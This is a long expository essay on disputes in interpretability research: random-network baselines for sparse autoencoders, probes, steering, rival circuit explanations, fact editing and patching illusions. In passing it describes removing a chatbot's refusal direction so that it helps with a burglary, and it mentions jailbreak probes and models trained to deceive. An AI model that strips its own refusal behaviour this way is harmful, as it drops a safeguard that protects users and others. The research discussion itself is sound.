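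Later researchers questioned the test itself. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on how the experimenter generates the random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that it also depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, nearly any map will highlight that object, whatever the network has learned. So the researchers used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and left a third random. For each trained network, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object it was trained to name. Both methods gave visibly different maps for the random network.

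That result partly answers the criticism of guided backpropagation, but it doesn't justify trusting a map because it looks right. It also means that a control needs as much thought as the experiment, since a usable method can fail a control that uses the wrong images.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) gave sparse autoencoders the same kind of test. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and several untrained versions of each. One version had random weights throughout, with the same average and spread as the trained weights. Another kept the trained *embeddings*, the numbers that represent each word or word fragment, and randomised everything else. A third was the model before training. As a lower baseline, they fed the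 trained model random noise, so that the same word produced different numbers every time.

They trained autoencoders on all of these, drew 100 features at random from each, and had a Llama model describe each feature from text that activated it. They then gave the model passages with certain words marked, and it used the description to judge whether those were the words that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

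In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken's team that such scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer.

Heap and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why an autoencoder can find features in a random network: text already consists of many things that each appear rarely. If the activations are *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the few things present and *D* holds a direction for each, then a random layer that multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* produces *WDz*. The layer changes the directions but not *z*, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover *z*.

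Other interpretability researchers replied that the scoring pipeline accounts for much of the result. A feature that fires on a single word is the easiest to describe, because "fires on the word *span*" predicts its activity perfectly, and random networks yield many such features. Bricken's team had also found many single-word features in a random network in 2023, along with others they couldn't make sense of.

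Heap and colleagues made measurements that support this reply. They calculated the entropy of each feature's activity, which is 0 bits if the feature fires on only one word and 3 bits if its activity is spread evenly over eight words. The entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract, but in random models it tended to be lower and didn't show that rise.

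A high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has recovered something the network learned. Trained networks may still contain learned features that autoencoders can find, and Heap and colleagues say they don't claim otherwise. But a paper that reports an average score without the score for a random network now omits the more informative of the two.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed its dictionary of directions at random values, and in another they did the same to the part that determines when each feature fires. In the third, the directions could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. On Gemma and Llama models, these baselines performed nearly as well as autoencoders without these restrictions.

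| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations that it reconstructs | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version with movable directions is less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could raise a direction's similarity with a useful target from about that level to about 0.6 without breaking the limit, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The autoencoder could therefore still learn a great deal. The completely frozen versions are the better control, and Korznikov and colleagues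 report that these also remained competitive.

Their other experiment tests autoencoders on a known signal, as Franklin would want. They built artificial activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when every direction was equally common. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right directions, though real features may be easier or harder to find than random ones.

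### Autoencoders against ordinary probes

Even an autoencoder that beats every random control may be no more useful than a simpler method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. They compared ordinary probes, which read the activations of Gemma 2 9B directly, with probes that read only the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes.

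The researchers simulated trying several methods on each task, selecting whichever did best on a validation set, and then using it on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly, which is possible because a method can score best on the validation set by luck. Autoencoders also brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, although they should have had a better chance there because a few meaningful features leave less room for overfitting. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, they often did worse than ordinary probes.

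Among the eight features that best separated the classes, one involved spotting the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in altered ones, and another concerned objects in scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant feature improved the probe a little, so some of the others probably matched the classes only by coincidence in the training data.

Kantamneni and Engels had wanted autoencoders to outperform simpler methods. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. For example, autoencoder features exposed faulty labels in one dataset, but simpler methods could find such problems too.

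In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B and tested them on new datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. They made the task harder by adding harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful question.

Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new data. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training set. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probes on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets.

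The team announced that it was lowering the priority of fundamental research on autoencoders, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. It planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason in writing, and differences between models. It would keep autoencoders as one tool among several, mainly for generating hypotheses and debugging. The announcement carried weight because the team had built Gemma Scope, but it isn't fully independent of the 113-task study because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

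Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, thought the probing experiments were valuable but weaker evidence about autoencoders than people supposed. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, one that split activations completely into human concepts, might not give better probes. The experiments tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, and that could be false however good the concepts are. He would accept a test in which people read the features' descriptions and used their judgement to choose which to keep. He also thought that when a plain classifier beats an autoencoder, researchers should lower their opinion of interpretability in general, because a probe that nobody interprets isn't an interpretability method.

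Nanda replied that the probing work was only one of his reasons. Other practical tests had failed, known defects were accumulating, and the few successes seemed contrived. He would also have accepted a small gap, but a large one suggested that the autoencoder had missed the relevant concept, or that "harmful intent" isn't a single concept in the model.

Marks seems right about probes restricted to a few features, but his objection doesn't cover another result from Smith and colleagues. They trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction of the activations, and it also did significantly worse on new data than a probe trained on the original activations. The probe trained on the reconstruction could use everything the autoencoder had kept, so the autoencoder must have lost something relevant to harmful requests.

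### Steering and the coffee feature

Steering is a fairer test in one respect, because it shows whether a feature affects what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts for each task. A language model gave each steered reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any of them pulls it down sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0.

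Asking the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by *fine-tuning* (training the model further). Autoencoders weren't competitive, and they also did worse than other methods at detecting concepts. One of the best detection methods subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Prompting reveals nothing about how the model works, and it has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. But someone who only wants a model to write about baseball has no reason to use an autoencoder.

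The benchmark took its concepts from the automated labels on Gemma Scope's features, so an autoencoder could lose points either because its feature did nothing useful or because the label was wrong.

In January 2026, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt examined such labels in Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They first reproduced the kind of demonstration that Anthropic had given with Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, the drink the model named as its favourite changed from a margarita to coffee.

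Other features with similar labels behaved differently. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another, supposedly about drinks such as wine and coffee, did not fire on the word "coffee" on its own but did fire on "cup of poison".

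Researchers found five coffee features in layer 18 and wrote a list of ten suitable terms for each. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have responded to its own list more strongly than the other four features did. By their figures, that happened for two of the five lists. Across all 32 layers, they found more than 150 features with "coffee" in the label. Three had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words and had different effects when used for steering.

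A feature labelled as discussions of climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens. An average over features hides cases like this, as Smith and colleagues had warned. Suppose 99 features have accurate labels and each fires on one token in 1,000, while one mislabelled feature fires on 96% of tokens. Then 99% of the labels are accurate, but the features they describe account for only about 9% of the activity.

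Steering strength was also a problem. The unsteered model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With the tennis feature at strength 1, it completed the sentence with soccer and didn't mention tennis. At strength 2, the output discussed tennis but then moved on to other sports.

Ronge and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so the cases don't show how common the failures are. They also didn't study Claude. They reply that a few easily found faults are reason enough to worry about any method meant for safety-critical use. I think the coffin feature is more encouraging than their title suggests. It responded to "coff", and suppressing it removed a word that starts with "coff", so its effect matches what activates it. The label was wrong, and a better test could have corrected it.

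Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried that remedy in May. They labelled Gemma Scope features with tags from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, selecting features that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one setting throughout. The selected features scored about as well on several forums as AxBench had reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but prompting still did better.

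This is a partial reversal. The good scores come from at most 50 matches between features and tags per run, out of a dictionary of about 131,000 features. When Jørgensen and Hansen drew 100 features at random and used their existing labels, the results were about as poor as AxBench's. The LoRA figure also comes from AxBench's own list of concepts, not the new, simpler labels. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen do show that some autoencoder features steer well and that careful labelling finds them.

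### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues think interpretability researchers keep rediscovering the same statistical precautions one method at a time. They propose treating every explanation as an estimate, like the result of a clinical trial, and testing it against stated alternatives.

A researcher first has to settle which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation to consider, and how to measure error. If *q* is a question about the network *C*, the error of an explanation *e* is

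*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(*q*(*C*), *S*ₑ(*q*)),

where *q*(*C*) is the network's true answer, *S*ₑ(*q*) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and *D* measures the difference. For the refusal direction, one question might be how many of a hundred harmful prompts the chatbot refuses once the direction is gone. If the explanation predicts none and the true number is 10, it is wrong by 10 refusals on that question. Averaging over many such questions shows how much of the behaviour the explanation gets right.

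The researcher then repeats the analysis on networks that lack the supposed mechanism. Suppose a probe detects harmful requests with 90% accuracy in the trained network, and the best of 20 randomised copies reaches 80%. The trained network ranks first out of 21, so the *p*-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Its advantage is 10 points over the best random copy, compared with 40 points over guessing. Randomising everything except the trained embeddings shows whether the information was already in the words, and testing a partly trained network can show whether it appeared early in training.

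Méloux and colleagues also want papers to report how much the result varies with the data, the random seed and the choice of method, and to say whether the claim is about correlation or cause. Much of this takes little extra computation, since some controls need only one more pass through the network and researchers can reuse saved activations. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and they don't expect every paper to use their notation.

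Under this scheme, a researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, although readers could see the choice. Méloux and colleagues answer the possible objection that the field needs better methods more than statistics by arguing that many recent improvements, including random baselines for autoencoders, are statistical remedies, though they aren't called that. That seems fair, and the reporting rules would be worth adopting even without the theory.

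Researchers regard random networks as a low bar. Two incompatible accounts of the same circuit can both do far better on the trained network than on any random copy, in which case the control gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

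## Rival explanations of the same result

Two groups trained the same kind of small network on the same task, and each found strong evidence for its own account of how the network works. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found no evidence that it does.

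### Shuffling three cards

The task comes from group theory. A *group* is a set of operations that people can combine and undo, such as the ways of shuffling a few cards. Three cards have six possible orders, so there are six shuffles, including the one that leaves every card in place. Two shuffles in a row always have the same effect as some single shuffle. For example, swapping the cards in positions 1 and 2, and then those in positions 2 and 3, has the same effect as moving the first card to the end.

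The network receives two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. The main experiments used five cards, which gives 120 shuffles and 14,400 pairs. Each neuron has one number for each possible first shuffle and one for each possible second shuffle. It adds the numbers for the two shuffles it receives and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A final layer turns these outputs into a score for each possible answer.

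Chughtai and colleagues' account can be pictured with an equilateral triangle whose corners are the three card positions. Swapping two cards reflects the triangle, and moving all three round rotates it by a third of a turn. A 2 × 2 matrix can describe each movement, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for doing one movement after the other. Mathematicians call such a set a *representation*, and call it *irreducible* if it doesn't split into smaller ones. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up matrices *A* and *B* for the two shuffles, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix *C* for each possible answer. The score for an answer is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of *ABC*⁻¹. The trace is largest for the right answer, because *ABC*⁻¹ is then the matrix that moves nothing.

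Stander and colleagues explain the result without matrices. Suppose a neuron helps test whether card 1 ends up in position 3. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some position *p*, and the second moves whatever is in some position *q* to position 3. Card 1 therefore ends up in position 3 only if *p* = *q*. A neuron that stores *p* for the first shuffle and −*q* for the second outputs *p* − *q*, or zero if that is negative. A second neuron with the signs reversed outputs *q* − *p* in the negative cases. If either neuron fires, card 1 isn't in position 3, and the final layer gives higher scores to answers that put it somewhere else. With enough neurons to cover every card and position, only the right answer scores well on all of them.

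The neuron only needs information about where the shuffle sends one card. Shuffles that send card 1 to the same position form a *coset*, and so do shuffles that move a card to position 3 from the same starting position. Stander and colleagues also found neurons that used more complicated cosets.

These accounts sound very different, but for three cards they give almost the same scores.

| Possible answer | Cards in the right place | Trace of *ABC*⁻¹ |
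|---|---|---|
| The right shuffle | 3 | 2 |
| Three shuffles that leave two cards the wrong way round | 1 | 0 |
| Two shuffles that leave every card in the wrong place | 0 | −1 |

The columns differ by exactly 1 in every row, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the network's answer. So if the scores follow the trace, they also follow the number of cards in the right place.

### Good evidence for both accounts

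Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores of their main five-card network. One consists of 4 × 4 matrices, and the other records only whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps. The two also explained nearly all the variation in the numbers stored for the two input shuffles. The hidden neurons contained the matrix product, although it explained only 11.3% of the variation in the neurons devoted to the 4 × 4 matrices.

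Ablation suggested that this small share was the important part. When the researchers removed the 4 × 4 product from the neurons, the network's loss (a measure of error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing the parts they treated as noise did no harm and often helped. They found similar patterns in seven groups and two types of network.

Stander and colleagues first noticed the same representations. Then they plotted one neuron's values and saw only a few distinct ones, each belonging to a coset. They trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. More than 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, most of them far less. When the researchers removed the neurons that didn't fit, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

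They also tried interventions that followed from their account.

| Change to the five-card networks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the numbers for the first and second shuffles | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one set of numbers | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets | 100% |
| Let neurons output the size of a negative sum instead of zero | 100% |

The last change also cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. This drop makes sense if the neurons test whether *p* equals *q*, because each neuron can now detect a difference in either direction without a second neuron. Stander and colleagues thought the matrix account gave no reason to expect the drop. They also looked for the matrix multiplication and found it only in the simple case of odd and even shuffles.

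The dispute was friendly. Stander and colleagues thanked Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending" him.

### The corners of the triangle

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network again for *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* and found structure that both groups had missed. The matrices in the matrix account move the triangle's corners onto one another. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron works with a set of points like these corners. They call this set a *ρ-set*, after the usual symbol for a representation.

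A neuron's number for a shuffle *x* is *b*ᵀ*ρ*(*x*)*a*, where *b* is a corner, *ρ*(*x*) is the matrix for the shuffle, and *a* is a fixed direction. The shuffle moves the corner, and the number measures how far the moved corner lies along *a*. This number is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. The corner has only three places to go, so the number takes at most three values and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that, conversely, any set of numbers with both properties must have this form.

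They also found that the network has at least one neuron for every pair of points in the set, all using the same direction *a*, and that the weights in the final layer depend on the same two points. There are nine such pairs for three cards and 25 for five.

Their account explained why five-card networks learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had observed in the original paper but couldn't explain. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the common matrices and ten for the rare ones, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common matrices and 100 for the rare ones.

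A test could decide between the accounts only if they predicted different results, so accuracy, the pattern of scores and the damage from ablation were of little use. Stander and colleagues' more specific interventions were also weak evidence, because Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction from a network that they knew the coset account couldn't describe. Wu and colleagues instead measured how much of the network's performance each account could guarantee.

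Their method builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network could depart from it. If the right answer leads by at least 10 points in the idealised network, and the differences between the networks could reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must give the right answer. If the differences could reduce the lead by 12, the method proves nothing about that pair of shuffles. The calculation must also take less time than trying all the pairs, since otherwise the explanation saves no work.

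| Method, on 100 five-card networks | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not given |
| ρ-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks actually did differ from their account. Some used different directions *a* for different neurons, and others lacked some of the pairs. The researchers claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained, a more modest claim than either earlier group made.

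The coset account may still be true despite its 0%. It leaves many of the weights unspecified, so Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about them in their calculation, and they concede that some of their assumptions may have been too harsh. The matrix account has a similar gap, since it doesn't specify how the neurons multiply matrices.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues open *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) with this dispute and say that differences in method made the two earlier papers impossible to compare. That seems too kind to both groups, since Stander and colleagues copied the original set-up closely. The problem was that each group had found a true property of individual neurons and treated it as a complete explanation.

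A recent proof supports part of the reconciliation. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, showed that training drives each neuron in a similar network towards a single irreducible representation. The weight matrices also take the simplest possible form and line up across layers, much as Wu and colleagues had observed. But the proof covers neurons that square their input, while those in the disputed networks set negative inputs to zero, so it doesn't settle how those networks work.

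### Where a model keeps a fact

The next dispute was about a claim with an obvious practical use. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle.

*Causal tracing* is a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. Researchers used it on GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which made "Seattle" less likely. They then restored the original activations at one layer and one word and measured how much of the probability came back.

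Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activations for the last part of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Much of this effect came from the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each word separately. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last part of its name.

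Meng and colleagues tested this by editing the model's weights. Their method, ROME, treats an MLP layer as a lookup table in which a pattern for the subject retrieves a pattern for what the model knows about it. It makes a small change to one layer so that "Space Needle" retrieves a pattern leading to "Paris". In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of tests, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. The model still preferred the right answer for similar subjects 75.4% of the time. Edits generalised best in the middle layers, near where tracing had found the strongest effects, and they took this as confirmation of where and how the model stored facts.

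Parts of the work have carried over to other models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to a language model that isn't a transformer. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated causal tracing in a two-layer toy model and found larger effects in the first MLP layer, a finding it treats as consistent with the original result.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing shows where to edit a particular fact, without disputing that tracing and editing work. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, and two averages can peak in similar layers even if the tracing and editing results for individual facts are unrelated.

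Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that the model GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and then edited the fact at those same layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

(probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before).

An edit's score is the fraction of the possible increase in probability that it achieves, so an edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits should have scored higher at layers with stronger tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between edit score and tracing effect was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero.

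| Information used to predict the success of an edit | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's edit scores averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most edits succeeded, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain, which weakens the result somewhat. But the conclusion held when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on reworded prompts and similar subjects, and when they tried other editing methods, a second model and another dataset.

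They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing, for instance by erasing or strengthening a fact. The closest match came from a rather artificial task, where the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

The experimental results of Meng and colleagues still hold, but successful editing is much weaker evidence about where a model stores facts than they supposed. Hase and colleagues think that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where someone can override it. An edit in one layer may override information built up in many others. Tracing may still locate the information correctly, but a successful edit can't confirm the location if edits elsewhere work just as well.

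### How a patch can mislead

Patching one direction in the activations, instead of a whole component, can produce a convincing effect even if the model never uses that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explained how this happens.

Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons, and later layers read only the second. A prompt about the Eiffel Tower produces the activations (2, 0), and one about the Colosseum produces (−2, 0). Only the first neuron distinguishes the prompts, and it has no effect on the answer. If a researcher copies both activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, the answer doesn't change, because the second neuron, which could affect it, is 0 in both runs.

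Now suppose she patches only the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The Eiffel Tower's activations lie 2/√2 along this direction and the Colosseum's lie −2/√2, a difference of 4/√2. Adding that amount of the direction to the Colosseum's activations gives

(−2, 0) + (4/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 2).

The patch has taken a difference from a neuron that doesn't affect the model's output and moved it to the second neuron, which normally stays silent and has now gone from 0 to 2. If that pushes the model towards "Paris", the diagonal will wrongly seem to store the city. Makelov and colleagues call the silent direction *dormant* and the one that doesn't affect the output *disconnected*.

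They found a real case in the "Mary and John" task, where a program that searches for directions with a strong effect found one in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged nearly irrelevant to the circuit. They don't reject the method altogether, because the same program also found a direction that the model does seem to use, which they confirmed with further experiments on the mechanism.

The illusion could also explain Hase and colleagues' results. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit, so an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

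In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed the search program, replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also rule out explanations that everyone would accept. Wu's group attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested the directions.

The disagreement is partly about what it means when patching the whole layer has no effect. The layer may not matter, or two real routes may cancel each other out, in which case patching one direction would expose a mechanism that patching the whole layer hides. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics allows both descriptions. They think real cancelling routes are unlikely, because their results suggest that directions that produce this pattern exist in nearly every MLP layer between two parts of a model that exchange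 information. This seems a good reason for doubt, though not proof. Anyone who reports an effect from a single direction should at least patch the whole component too, and explain the difference if the larger patch has less effect.

### Two circuits with the same answers

In the illusion, a false explanation passes a test. Sometimes, though, several explanations pass every test because the network contains several circuits that each perform the task.

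Take a network that decides whether two inputs, *a* and *b*, are different, where each is 0 or 1. It has four neurons, and each outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- *h*₁ = *a* − *b*
- *h*₂ = *b* − *a*
- *h*₃ = *a* + *b*
- *h*₄ = *a* + *b* − 1

The network's score is *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ − 2*h*₄, and it outputs "different" if the score is above ½. Circuit A consists of the first two neurons and subtracts one input from the other. Circuit B consists of the other two neurons and counts the 1s, then subtracts 2 if there are two.

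| Inputs | Circuit A alone | Circuit B alone | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½, ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

On the four normal inputs, the circuits produce identical outputs, and either one alone gives all the network's answers. Each circuit needs all its neurons, since removing any of them causes a mistake when the circuit works alone. A researcher who found circuit A first could run the usual checks and publish it as *the* circuit, and a colleague who found circuit B could do the same.

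The last two rows use inputs that the network was never meant to handle, and the circuits give conflicting outputs on them. The network outputs "different" for both. Circuit A matches the network only on the last row and circuit B only on the row above it, so a researcher needs both circuits to predict what the whole network will do.

Maxime Méloux and his colleagues did this exercise systematically in 2025. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, many different circuits, interpretations and matches between network and algorithm passed the accepted tests at the same time. In statistical terms, the explanation wasn't *identifiable*, meaning the researchers couldn't single out one candidate from the evidence. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because they had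 already tried every possible input.

One of those accepted tests is *causal abstraction*. A researcher proposes an algorithm, matches each of its steps to some part of the network's activations, and checks that changing a step has the same effect as changing the matching activations. The result depends on how complicated the matching can be. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that with no limit on this complexity, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also got a perfect score on the "Mary and John" task from language models with random weights, which can't do the task, because the matching was powerful enough to perform the task itself. Lan and colleagues conclude that an audit has to examine the assumptions behind a match as well as its score. In practice, most researchers allow only simple, linear matches, which avoids the problem but assumes that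 networks store information linearly.

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar question about features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only around 30% of the features appeared in both. The language model hadn't changed, so the differences came entirely from the tool. (Chughtai and colleagues had also found differences between seeds, but they were retraining the network itself, which then learned different representations.)

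A feature that appears with only one seed could still be real. If a model has millions of features, two dictionaries might each capture a different sample of them. So a researcher who finds no "deception" feature in one dictionary can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception. If the feature does appear, the researcher should check whether it also appears with other seeds. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

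### Telling rivals apart

Some rival explanations differ in ways that hardly matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits had different connections but interchangeable internal activations, so anyone who wants to know what the model computes can use any of the circuits. Similarly, a developer can use either of two dictionaries if both help find the same bug.

Whether two explanations are rivals can also depend on how much detail they give. Small networks that add numbers on a clock face (where 9 + 5 makes 2) represent each number as a point on a circle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two supposed mechanisms for adding them. If the two points lie at angles *α* and *β*, a "clock" network finds the point at the angle *α* + *β*, which requires multiplication. A "pizza" network just adds the points' coordinates. Yet *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm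 for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same abstract algorithm. Clock and pizza are different mechanisms to somebody who wants to edit one neuron, but they may be the same to somebody who wants to know what kind of solution networks tend to learn.

Other rival explanations make different predictions, so an experiment can separate them. For the two circuits above, a single unusual input was enough. Campregher and colleagues separated two accounts of fact-promoting heads by using prompts that were true. An intervention that works as predicted is much less informative if the rival explanation predicts the same result, as with the shuffling networks.

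Removing the refusal direction makes the chatbot help with a burglary, and this result could also have more than one explanation. The direction might represent harmful intent, or it might represent words connected with crime. To tell which, a researcher could measure the direction on two requests. One asks for a summary of a detective novel, which is full of crime but harmless. The other avoids suspicious words but asks for help poisoning a neighbour's dog. She would first have to think of the second explanation, though, and she might not do so just by checking the original experiment more carefully.

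## A canonical claim reopened: superposition and the readable neuron

For about six years, much of the field accepted the superposition hypothesis as the explanation for why neurons are hard to interpret. Under this hypothesis, features overlap, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated features. The hypothesis was the main argument for building sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata wrote that he and his colleagues had misread the example they used to introduce it.

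### Cars, cats and dogs

When Olah and colleagues presented InceptionV1's curve detectors in 2020, they warned that not every neuron would be so easy to interpret. One neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They ruled out a subtle visual feature common to cats and cars, because the artificial images that activated the neuron suggested it was detecting whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

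Neurons with several meanings make circuits hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and a researcher can't examine any of them separately.

The same article described a circuit that seemed to explain how such neurons arise. In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer could have kept a pure car detector, but instead it spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected other things, especially dogs. Because the network had a clean car feature before mixing it with others, Olah and colleagues concluded that the mixing was "in some sense, deliberate". They suggested that it saved neurons and did little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together, because a later layer could still determine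 which was present.

The weights showed the car feature spreading across neurons, but the hypothesis also requires a later layer that recovers the feature, and the article didn't identify one. Olah and colleagues did call their general claims about networks speculative, and they noted that Theodor Schwann, a founder of cell theory, had made three claims about cells and been badly wrong about one.

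### Three features in two neurons

The September 2022 article on toy models gave the hypothesis its mathematics. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to store three features: cars, dogs and boats. It can give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between them:

- cars: (1, 0)
- dogs: (−0.5, 0.87)
- boats: (−0.5, −0.87)

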